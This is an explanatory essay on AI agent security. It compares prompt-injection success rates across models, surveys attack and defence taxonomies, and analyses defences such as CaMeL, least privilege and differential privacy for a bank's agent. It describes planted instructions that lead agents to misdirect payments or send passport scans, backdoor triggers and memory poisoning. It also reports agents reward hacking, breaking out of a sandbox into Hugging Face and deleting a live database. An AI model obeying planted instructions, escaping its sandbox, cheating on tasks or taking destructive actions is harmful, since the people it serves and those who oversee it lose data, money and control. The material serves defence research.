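The formula overestimates the attacker's success here, probably because it applies an average rate to tasks whose rates differ. Suppose a planted instruction works 10% of the time on one of an agent's ten tasks and never on the other nine. The average rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that after 100 attempts at each task, the attacker will have succeeded at 63% of them. He will almost certainly have succeeded at only one task, which is 10%.

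The formula can also underestimate the risk. It assumes that p stays constant, but an attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next. A bank can reduce k by blocking the attacker after the third attempt.

### AgentDojo and the 2025 hijacking test

AgentDojo, a well-known test built by researchers at ETH Zurich, measures how easily outsiders can hijack an agent. It has four simulated environments (an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking), each with its own tools. Every scenario combines a legitimate task from the user with a malicious task planted in data that the agent reads. In the banking environment, for example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill that contains an instruction to send money to someone else. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

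In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published a test of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the workspace tasks to develop new attacks against this model, and tried them on workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

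The model was the same in both measurements. The 11% rate measured only its resistance to attacks that its developers could already have studied. The 81% figure is now out of date for Claude, but the gap is a good reason to check whether attackers had a chance to adapt whenever a test reports a low rate.

CAISI also looked at five malicious tasks separately. They included sending a harmless email to a stranger, downloading and running a malicious program, and a ransom attack that involved emailing out the user's five largest files and deleting the originals. The average success rate was 57%, but this figure gives every task equal weight regardless of the harm it could cause. Running the malicious program succeeded often and could enable many other attacks. The ransom attack succeeded less often but would do far more damage than the harmless email.

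When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It would have been almost 100% if every attempt at every task had an independent 57% chance of success.

### Injection rates in 2026

Older tests have since become too easy for the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have "saturated" the commonly used robustness tests, doing so well that the tests reveal little more. Evaluators have turned to competitions among human attackers and to attack programs that adapt to their target.

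*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a large competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. More capable models were not consistently safer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. An attacker can therefore develop an attack against the most resistant model and reuse it on others.

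Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the competition and 4.7% of the time in the Gray Swan test described earlier. The competition counted every attempt, however weak, while the Gray Swan test used only very strong attacks, which probably explains much of the difference.

In July 2026, Anthropic published comparable figures for several newer models in its system card for Claude Opus 5. (A system card is a developer's own report on testing a model.) Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

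| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

Single attack attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.8. But in a programming environment, an adaptive attack program succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8, or 2.09% with Anthropic's extra safeguards switched on, according to VentureBeat. These two programming figures are more relevant than the 0.5% to a bank that wants an agent to write software.

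The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 web-browsing scenarios. This is impressive, but it doesn't prove that attacks never succeed. If attacks succeeded in 2.3% of such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successes about 5% of the time.

Gray Swan began publishing its own comparison in late 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's models had slightly higher rates. The worst result was 94.3%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Models with open weights, such as Nemotron, generally did worse, and anyone can download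 them and run them without the developer's safeguards. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings, which makes them more independent than a system card.

PromptArmor, another security company, says attacks in its *FrontierBreach* test succeeded against models from every provider. The test uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor also says it is the only known test in which attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon have succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with the 2.5% attack success rate Gray Swan reported for that model.

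A 2% success rate over 15 attempts is low for one fraudster targeting one bank, but a fraudster who made 15 attempts at each of 1,000 banks whose agents resembled the test scenarios could expect to succeed at about 20 of them.

These rates measure only attacks. Gray Swan also measured harm without an attacker by testing for reward hacking in 25 scenarios. iAfrica reports reward hacking rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The bank would need both kinds of figure, because an agent that resists every planted comment can still cheat on its own task.

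### What researchers have studied

Published research covers some threats to agents much better than others. Of the 66 studies that Baek and colleagues reviewed in September 2026, only 22 both tested an attack on an agent and released some code, data or prompts that others could inspect. Most of these 22 studied attacks on a single agent's prompts and reasoning, memory or tools. They covered long tasks, people working alongside agents and large groups of agents less. Ten of the 11 standard tests that the review examined came from the same 22 studies, so the tests add little independent evidence.

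*Agents of Chaos* counted distinct methods of attack instead of studies. It found 284 in 98 sources:

| Class of attack | Distinct attacks | Sources covering it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, MCP and actions | 70 | 21 |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | 38 |
| Agent skills and supply chain | 51 | 17 |
| Memory and retrieval poisoning | 34 | 21 |
| Computer-use and programming agents | 24 | 10 |
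| Backdoors and other triggers | 19 | 14 |
| Multi-agent attacks | 18 | 12 |
| Manipulation of goals, tasks and plans | 11 | 4 |

A reworded version of the same trick does not count as a new attack, so a method that criminals use every day can count the same as one that nobody has used outside a laboratory. The counts also depend on judgement. Two researchers working separately recorded 280 and 251 attacks, but only 164 appeared on both lists before they settled their differences. They chose the same class for 79% of the attacks that both had classified.

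Neither review can show whether agents face more threats than static models. Baek and colleagues left out studies of model extraction, membership inference and training-data poisoning unless the attack involved something specific to agents. *Agents of Chaos* left out adversarial examples that don't lead an agent to act. Goal manipulation has the fewest entries, possibly only because few people have studied it.

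### OWASP's two lists

OWASP, the non-profit that ranks software weaknesses, keeps one list for applications that use a language model as a component and another for agents, in which the model is an actor with tools and memory. The lists overlap, and OWASP says that neither covers everything.

| Rank | Language-model applications, August 2026 (2025 rank) | Agents, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection (1) | Agent goal hijack |
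| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure (2) | Tool misuse |
| 3 | Excessive agency (6) | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain (3) | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning (4) | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption (10) | Memory and context poisoning |
| 7 | Misinformation (9) | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (7) | Cascading failures |
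| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses (8) | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling (5) | Rogue agents |

Excessive agency means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Its rise from sixth to third fits the spread of agents. That rise moved the entries in third and fourth down one place each, so the fall of data and model poisoning from fourth to fifth is no evidence that poisoning has become less dangerous.

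The ranking has no separate entry for model extraction. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* mentions model cloning as one result of unbounded consumption, in which an application allows excessive use. Unbounded consumption rose four places, mainly because attackers can now trigger very expensive computation at little cost to themselves, so its rise is weak evidence of a growing threat from model theft.

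The list for agents is based on the judgement of hundreds of contributors and reviewers. When Sotiropoulos and colleagues announced it, they named a real case for six of the ten risks. They named none for the abuse of identities and privileges, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures or the exploitation of people's trust in agents. Insecure communication and cascading failures concern connected systems, where experiments are also scarce.

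### Where votes and incidents disagreed

For its 2026 list of security risks to language-model applications, OWASP checked its members' votes against recorded incidents for the first time. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built classifiers to sort the incidents, 6,639 of which contained enough detail. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want one unusual year to outweigh the experience of hundreds of practitioners.

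Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency ranked similarly in the practitioner vote and the incident record. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the two rankings differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top of the incident record. Misinformation here includes a model's own mistakes, which can do more damage when an agent acts on them.

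The weights alone do not explain why injection stayed first. If it ranked first in the vote and eleventh in the incidents, its average rank would be

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

If sensitive information disclosure came second in both rankings, its average rank would be 2, which would put it first. OWASP must have used more than ranks, perhaps the size of injection's lead in the vote.

OWASP explains the low count by saying that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that defences are working. They may be, but the count would also be low if few criminals had tried injection yet, or if companies had classified successful injections by their consequences, such as a leak of private data. To distinguish between these explanations, OWASP would need to know how many attacks companies had blocked and how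 many had succeeded unnoticed.

An entry in a vulnerability database usually describes a flaw that somebody could exploit, so it doesn't necessarily record an incident. EchoLeak has such an entry, although Microsoft said the flaw affected no customers.

### Attacks that nobody reports

An attack enters the public record only if somebody notices it, recognises it as an attack and reports it. For each kind of attack, the expected number of reports is roughly

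reports = attacks × P(noticed) × P(reported, if noticed)

Suppose that in one year attackers poison 100 models and agents wrongly delete 20 databases. Owners notice 2% of the poisonings and 90% of the deletions, and report half of what they notice. The record will contain one poisoning and nine deletions, although poisoning was five times as common.

These numbers are invented, but the bias plausibly runs in this direction. A company usually notices a missing database the same day, whereas a poisoned model can pass every ordinary test and a stolen one keeps working for its owner. The lack of well-documented thefts and poisonings is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

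Some attacks on agents are just as hard to notice, such as a poisoned memory that has no effect for weeks. The intrusion into Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents, but OpenAI still took days to realise that its own agents were responsible. Incident records probably undercount hard-to-notice attacks on both kinds of system, and they overrepresent failures that stop something from working.

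## Which defences carry over from models to agents?

If the bank puts the model from its answering assistant inside an agent, its existing defences for the training data and the weights still work, because the agent contains the model. But those defences were built to stop attackers who tamper with training data, alter an input slightly or send many queries. The agent also needs defences that cover the text it reads while running and the actions it takes.

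### Filtering and provenance

Before training, developers can filter the data with programs that remove suspicious or low-quality text. Filtering doesn't always work, and some of the planted comments in Graf and colleagues' simulations got through.

Developers can also keep provenance records, which list where each item came from. A record can include a hash, a short code computed from the content. Any change to the content almost certainly changes the hash, so a developer can detect when a page has been replaced, for example by somebody who bought its expired web address. This catches changes made after the developer recorded the hash, but not content that was false from the start.

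Both measures still lower the chance that an agent's model has a backdoor, and developers can apply them to the traces that student agents learn from. The bank can also store a hash of each approved tool description, so that its software can refuse a description that has changed. However, most of the malicious MCP servers in Ox Security's study were already malicious in the first version it saw, and *Agents of Chaos* points out that even a signed tool may contain a malicious description. The bank also can't use hashes to check next week's web pages, because it has no approved version to compare them with.

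### Certified robustness

In adversarial training, developers train a model on altered inputs paired with the correct answers. This makes the model more resistant to similar alterations but does not guarantee resistance to others. Certified robustness is a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the model's answer to a particular input.

The linear spam filter described earlier has a simple certificate. If an attacker can change each feature by at most ε, the score can move by at most

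ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|)

With 1,000 weights of size 0.01 and an ε of 0.1, an attacker can change the score by at most 1.0. A message that scores 1.3 therefore stays blocked under any change within ε, but one that scores 0.6 may not.

For neural networks, developers can use randomised smoothing. The software adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has probability p, above one half, then the answer cannot change unless the attacker's total change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) reaches

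R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.84, R is about 0.5. The software has to estimate p from samples, which adds a small chance of error.

The certificate holds even against an attacker who knows all the model's weights, and it still holds for a component inside an agent, such as a classifier that checks passport scans. But it doesn't help against prompt injection, because it covers only small changes to the input and the fraudster's comment adds whole sentences.

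### Query limits

A query limit caps how many questions one customer can ask. For the simplest models, a limit of n queries can guarantee that an attacker who needs n + 1 equations cannot solve for the weights. For a large language model, a limit only slows copying, since attackers can open more accounts.

A query limit still restricts an attacker who uses the agent directly. If the agent retrieves four memories per request and the bank allows ten requests a day, one account can extract at most 40 memories a day. The limit is much weaker against skill stealing, which can succeed within a few attempts. It doesn't stop an attack through a planted comment, because the fraudster never sends a query and the officer's own request triggers the attack. The bank can limit actions instead. If the agent can send only 50 emails a day, an injection can misuse at most 50 that day.

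### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can depend on any one record. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. This factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 3,000 when ε is 8, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Developers usually enforce the limit by capping how far each example can move the weights and then adding random noise, which tends to make the model less accurate. Most practical versions also allow the probability to exceed the e^ε limit by a small amount, δ.

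The definition directly limits membership inference. Let S contain every model that would make the attacker conclude that a certain customer was in the training data. By the inequality, his true-positive rate cannot exceed e^ε times his false-positive rate. With ε at 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can identify at most 0.27% of members. Attack B in the earlier example identified 10% of members at that false-positive rate, which is possible only if ε is at least ln 100, or about 4.6. The limit holds even if the attacker has the weights and unlimited computing power. It is weaker for a customer with several records, since the factor for ten records is e^(10ε).

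Now suppose the agent opens a customer's file. The model's output is again

y = f_θ(s, u, d)

where d is now the file. Differential privacy restricts what the weights θ can reveal about the training data D, but the file enters later, as an input. Even if ε were 0, so that the weights revealed nothing about any training record, the agent could still copy the passport number from d into an email. Adding noise to the file would not solve this, because an identity check needs the exact number.

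The training records keep their protection when the model is used in an agent. The inequality still applies to anything an attacker computes from the weights alone, however many tools the developer adds. But the bank probably also keeps those records in its database, and if the agent can open them there, an attacker doesn't need to get them from the weights.

### Are the older defences insufficient?

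Gupta and colleagues write that defences such as adversarial training and differential privacy are "insufficient for agentic deployments", because the research behind them assumes systems that don't act on their own or keep goals. They offer no experiment to support this, but the claim is right about the system as a whole. Differential privacy protects the training data but not the files an agent reads while working, and adversarial training on slightly altered images doesn't teach an agent whose instructions to follow.

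The bank should still keep both defences. Without differential privacy, an agent's model can reveal memorised training records just as a static model can. Developers have also applied the idea behind adversarial training to prompt injection by training models to ignore planted instructions.

How well an agent resists injection depends on the model inside it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran the same 949 injection tests on agents built on five different models, with no added defence around the model. The attacks succeeded in 36.1% of tests with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. The study doesn't show how much of the difference comes from training against injection, and the researchers warn that stronger attacks adapted to GPT-5.5 may succeed.

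### Least privilege and sandboxing

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that many published filters for injected text have failed adaptive testing, in which attackers adjust their methods to the defence. Designers therefore also limit what a deceived agent can access.

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs, such as access to the files of category A customers. The database enforces this limit, so it holds even if an attacker completely deceives the model. It also holds when there is no attacker, so Replit's agent could not have deleted SaaStr's live database if it had been given access only to a development copy.

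As with Hardy's capabilities, an attacker can still misuse permissions that the task requires. Choosing the right permissions is also hard. Gupta and colleagues suggest adjusting them to each task, but acknowledge that this takes detailed knowledge of the context, which is often unavailable. Somebody will complain if the bank grants too few permissions and the agent stops working, but nobody may notice that it has granted too many until an attack.

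A sandbox is a restricted environment that keeps a program away from the rest of the computer or network. It confines the damage as long as it has no gaps. OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no internet access during the ExploitGym test, yet they broke into Hugging Face. A useful agent also needs some outside contact, and an attacker may be able to use any permitted route. In EchoLeak, researchers used an approved site this way. *Agents of Chaos* adds that sandboxes only limit the damage malicious content can do and don't keep it out of the agent's prompt.

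### Human approval

The bank can require a person to approve certain actions. Gupta and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches for flights on its own but asks before paying more than £300. If the payment software enforces the rule, an agent that is deceived or careless cannot make a larger payment without approval. The rule also needs to limit total spending, or the agent could make ten payments of £299.

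Approval protects the bank only if the officer can recognise a bad request. *Agents of Chaos* notes that an agent may give a misleading reason for an action, or spread a dangerous action over several steps that each look harmless. If an agent makes 1,000 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, the officer needs more than eight hours a day to check them all. She may start approving requests without reading them, and waiting for approval removes much of the speed the bank wanted from an agent.

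Gupta and colleagues suggest having a second AI system check the first. This saves time, but an attacker may be able to deceive the checker too. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to an earlier defence that uses a language model to audit an agent's actions.

### Memory provenance and rollback

An agent's software can store the source of every memory and link each memory to the ones it came from. If the bank discovers the false rule about family foundations, an engineer can delete everything the agent derived from the fraudster's comment. The software can also exclude memories that came from public web pages when it selects where to send passport scans.

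Gupta and colleagues propose cryptographic checks to show that nobody has altered the stored memory. These work against an intruder who edits the database directly. They don't detect a false rule that the agent saved through the normal route, because the stored text is exactly what the agent wrote.

Rollback restores an earlier snapshot of the memory. If the snapshot is older than the attack, this removes the poison even when the engineer cannot identify every poisoned entry. If the agent saved the false rule on day 20 and the bank discovers it on day 41, restoring the snapshot from day 19 also erases three weeks of legitimate records. Neither deletion nor rollback can recall a passport scan that the agent has already sent.

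### Labelling data by trust

Information-flow control labels data and blocks labelled data from certain actions. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, use two labels in their examples, U for untrusted and S for secret. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result carries the labels of both:

label(x combined with y) = label(x) ∪ label(y)

If the agent writes an email that combines text from a web page, labelled U, with a customer's date of birth, labelled S, the email carries both labels. The bank could set its payment tool to refuse instructions labelled U and its outside email tool to refuse text labelled S. The software checks where the data came from, not whether the text looks malicious, so rewording the text doesn't help an attacker.

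These rules protect the bank against anyone who can write text the agent reads, as long as the software labels every source correctly and checks every action. But in an ordinary agent, the model reads everything in one prompt. Once it has read one web page, its next request may depend on that page, so the software has to label the request U and block most useful actions.

### CaMeL on a bank task

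CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, avoids this problem by using two models, following a design Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model plans the task and never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text instead.

Suppose the officer asks the agent to read the regulator's page and email every category A customer a list of the documents they must provide. The fraudster's comment, which asks for passport scans, is on the page. CaMeL would handle the task roughly like this:

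1. The privileged model receives the officer's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the page, has the quarantined model list the required documents, looks up the category A customers and emails the list to each of them.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the page and labels it untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the page, including the comment, and returns a list. The interpreter labels the list untrusted too.
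4. The interpreter gets the customers' addresses from the bank's database and labels them trusted.
5. Before each email, the interpreter checks the labels on the address and the text against the bank's policy. It then sends the email or refuses.

The program contains no step that collects passport scans, and nothing on the page can add one. This property, which researchers call control-flow integrity, holds even if the quarantined model follows every instruction in the comment.

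But the quarantined model could still return a false list that tells customers to send their scans to the fraudster's address. A policy against untrusted text in outgoing emails would block that list, but it would also block the genuine one, which comes from the same page. The bank could have the officer approve the list before the agent sends it, though this would take some of her time.

CaMeL also treats the privileged model's program as trusted. If that model had a backdoor triggered by mentions of family foundations, the officer's own request could trigger it, and only the policy checks could then prevent harm. Defences of the training data therefore still matter. CaMeL would also not stop a plan to block customers' cards before the deadline unless the bank had a policy against it.

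### What the protection costs

Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with its policy checks on and off. They compared it with Randori, their own agent, which has a similar design. Each agent attempted 16 tasks three times without an attack, and the researchers then ran each task with nine different attacks. Not all the CaMeL runs finished, so the last column counts only those that did:

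| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 432 of 432 |

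The policy checks stopped the last few attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. The exact size of that drop is uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks. Most of the protection came from writing the plan before reading any untrusted text. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a step that a plan for the user's task would not normally contain.

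Randori completed more tasks because its planning model can endorse certain untrusted data, or mark it as acceptable for a particular action. Without endorsement, Randori with MiMo-v2.5 completed 26 tasks instead of 31. In both successful attacks on Randori, the task was to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own payment request. The labels mark both the genuine file and the forged one as coming from outside, so they cannot be used to tell the two apart. Information-flow control therefore cannot protect the bank from a forged document if its agent is supposed to make any payment described in an outside document.

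Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's labelling. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich and removes the mark only if her balance is low. When her balance is high, the program skips that step, so the mark never receives the secret label, even though it reveals something about her balance. Randori's developers produced a computer-checked proof that its labels prevent such leaks, assuming the bank has labelled its data sources correctly.

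### CaMeL's successors

Agents that each use CaMeL can still be unsafe together. Suppose the compliance agent asks a messaging agent to send customers a summary of the regulator's page. The summary becomes part of the messaging agent's instructions, so that agent's privileged model treats the fraudster's words as if they came from a trusted user. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated such an attack and built multi-CaMeL to prevent it. In multi-CaMeL, agents exchange instructions and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that includes a tool's output.

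In a test that divided AgentDojo's tasks among several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. On a separate set of professional tasks, using CaMeL separately lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by only another 3.2. For the two strongest models, separate CaMeL lowered the rate by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85. These tests did not include security policies, so a bank's agents would probably complete fewer tasks if the bank added strict ones.

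Agents that operate a computer through screenshots are harder to protect this way, because the planning model has to plan for screens it will never see. Foerster and colleagues' version writes plans with about 40 branches on average, compared with about four in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. It kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still cannot add a step to the plan, but can influence which branch the agent takes. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because its plan included closing such notices.

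CaMeL's policies check one moment at a time, so they cannot naturally express a requirement about the whole task, such as that every customer must eventually receive a notice. *CaMeLoT* (2026) addresses this by adding temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. A bank with a 90-day deadline needs such requirements as well as rules about what its agent must never do.

### How many defences have researchers tested?

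Most defences for agents have much less evidence behind them than CaMeL. *Agents of Chaos* found 660 pairings in which a source explicitly linked a defence to a particular attack. Researchers had directly assessed the defence against that attack in only 278 of them:

| Rating | Meaning | Pairings | Share of all 660 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Addresses the core of the attack and leaves little chance of success | 32 | 5% |
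| Partial | Helps noticeably but leaves important gaps | 107 | 16% |
| Limited | Weak, indirect or easily broken | 139 | 21% |
| Not evaluated | No direct assessment against that attack | 382 | 58% |

The defences rated limited include a perplexity filter and rephrasing the user's query, both of which researchers tried against AgentPoison, and further training on clean data to remove a backdoor from an agent.

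The ratings depend on the reviewers' judgement. Before they settled their differences, the two reviewers agreed on the type of defence in 69% of the cases they could compare, but on the part of the system the defence acts on in only 41%.

Of the 452 defences in the review, 388 try to prevent or detect an attack, while only 48 limit the damage when one succeeds. An untested defence isn't necessarily weak. The bank can know without an experiment that an agent with no way to send data out cannot send passport scans to a fraudster, but it still has to test whether its software has closed every route.

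## Is the line between the two kinds of threat sound?

A bank that accepts the Kent paper's distinction would separate threats to data and models from threats that arise because a system acts, remembers or pursues goals over time. It could then assign each group to a different team, but this works only if most threats clearly belong to one group or the other.

### Six risks in two columns

Gupta and colleagues compare six risks in a table. Their slides for the April 2026 talk use different wording for static systems in several places:

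| Risk | Static system, in the paper | Static system, in the slides | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions, including prompt injection | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs | Altered goals, decisions or plans |
| Tool misuse and privilege escalation | Not applicable, because it takes no action on its own | Lesser or no harm at all | Unauthorised use of tools and services |
| Memory poisoning | Not applicable, because it is stateless | Lesser or no harm at all | Lasting changes to the agent's knowledge or preferences |
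| Goal manipulation, drift and misalignment | Not possible, because people set its goals from outside | It cannot create sub-goals | Gradual departure from the intended goal |
| Multi-agent vulnerabilities | Not affected, because the effect stops at one output | Lesser or no harm at all | Damage across many agents |
| Identity, authentication and lifecycle | It follows predefined logic | It has no identity with delegated authority | It has its own digital identity and delegated permissions |

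According to the paper, four of the six risks cannot affect a static system at all. For memory poisoning, this is true by definition, because a static system is defined as having no memory. The claim therefore doesn't apply to real products that only answer questions but still remember their users.

"Lesser or no harm at all" is a different claim, because it means a static system might face the risk, and testing it would require measuring the harm. Gupta and colleagues don't explain the change, and they may only have been shortening the slide. The slides' wording fits real products better, but it makes the difference between the two kinds of threat one of degree rather than kind.

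The table also includes only risks that agents face, and it omits model extraction, membership inference and poisoned training data. These threats could not be marked "not applicable" to agents, because an agent contains a trained model. Hardly any threats apply only to static models, although some do require an agent.

### Where other researchers draw the line

Baek and colleagues draw a similar line in their review, which came partly from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. They exclude extraction and poisoning studies that have no agent-specific mechanism, even if the same attack might also work on an agent.

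This rule sorts attacks by how they work and what they lead to, so data poisoning can count as either kind of threat. BadAgent, which plants backdoors through fine-tuning data, is in the review because its triggers make an agent take harmful actions. A backdoor that only made a classifier mislabel photographs would not qualify. Without the rule, a review of agent security would also have to cover most research on model security, so its use is only weak evidence that the threats themselves differ.

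Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security*, give a more substantial argument for drawing a line. They say that protecting each model, tool and computer individually can miss failures that come from interaction. For example, several agents might investigate a possible break-in at a bank. One misreads a pattern in the logs, and the others repeat its summary until it looks like a consensus. Nobody has broken into any of the agents, and each might pass a test on its own.

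Abuadbba and colleagues put memory poisoning, prompt injection and tool misuse in their "Core" layer, whose threats they describe as largely technical and well documented. Gupta and colleagues put the same three among the threats that autonomy introduces or makes worse. Both teams think agents need a new approach to security, but they disagree about which threats make it necessary.

### Four threats out of seventy

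Most threats to AI systems are old data-security problems under new names, according to Abdullah Garcia, in *The True Nature of Most Threats Behind AI-ML*, a 2026 talk. Garcia is a cybersecurity architect at the bank JPMorgan Chase, though he was giving his own opinions. He took six industry catalogues of threats and sorted the entries by their main route of attack:

| Class of threat | Entries | Data-centric | Found only in this class |
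|---|---|---|---|
| General | 42 | 27 (64%) | Not given |
| Generative | 16 | 10 (63%) | 0 |
| Agentic | 70 | 20 (29%) | 4 (6%) |

Of the 70 agentic entries, 15 come from an OWASP catalogue and 55 from Maestro, a Cloud Security Alliance catalogue. Garcia found only two threats in each that are specific to agents. If he is right, all but a few of the 70 entries also apply to systems that are not agents.

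The result depends heavily on his definitions. He counted something as data if it exists as bits and its content shapes how the model behaves. This includes training examples, weights, prompts, retrieved documents, tool results and logs, but not the model's architecture, training algorithms, networks, identity and access systems, or human procedures. By this rule, a fraudster's comment on a regulator's page, a false memory, a stolen file of weights and an altered photograph are all data threats. Gupta and colleagues would put these four in different groups.

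The data-centric share falls from 64% for general threats to 29% for agentic ones, even though the rule is so broad that one might expect nearly every threat to an agent to count as a data threat. Garcia presents the three shares as a single pattern despite this drop. If he put no threat in both columns, 46 of the 70 are neither data-centric nor specific to agents. By his definition, these must involve things like permissions, identities, networks or human oversight. This suggests that agent security involves different parts of a system, even if few of the threats are new.

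That is still weak evidence, because a catalogue's compilers choose what to include. They may leave data poisoning out of a list for agents because another list already covers it, which would lower the data-centric share. Garcia calls the 42 general threats "distinct", but 42 is the sum of the entries in three catalogues (12 + 10 + 20), so a threat that appears in all three would count three times. The slides also don't list the four agent-specific threats, so others cannot check whether they would have chosen the same ones.

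The bank also needs to know whether existing remedies will work, even if a threat isn't new. Garcia argues that every threat to generative AI has an equivalent in older machine learning, and attributes these threats to familiar failures such as poor input checking. But an old remedy may not work on the new version of a threat, because a language model cannot separate commands from data as a database program can. Garcia's advice covers actions as well as data, since he recommends least privilege for whatever an agent uses to act.

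### Inherited attacks

Vassilev and colleagues argue that many attacks on generative models also work on agents, because an agent relies on such a model to plan and carry out its actions. Tools add risk, because an attacker who hijacks an agent may be able to run code or steal data. Their NIST taxonomy lists indirect prompt injection as an attack on generative AI and treats agent hijacking as one possible result.

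On this view, the bank's answering assistant and its agent face the same attack with different consequences:

expected loss = p × L

The model largely determines how likely an attack is to fool it, while the agent's tools and permissions largely determine the average loss when that happens. Since each new permission can raise that loss a little, there is no point at which one kind of threat turns into the other.

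This explains prompt injection well, but it leaves out other things that change in an agent, such as memory, which affects how long an attack lasts, and messages between agents, which affect how many systems it reaches. Vassilev and colleagues mention memory and planning only as features an agent may have. Their taxonomy also leaves out harm that occurs without an attacker.

Poisoning a retrieval store can have a lasting effect even when no agent is involved. Vassilev and colleagues list this poisoning among the injection attacks on generative AI, and describe research in which a single poisoned document was enough for the attack to work.

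### Four systems near the line

A recommender that retrains every night is hard to classify as static or agentic. Gupta and colleagues list recommendation engines as non-agentic, and the model is static between training runs. But its recommendations affect what customers click, and those clicks become its next training data.

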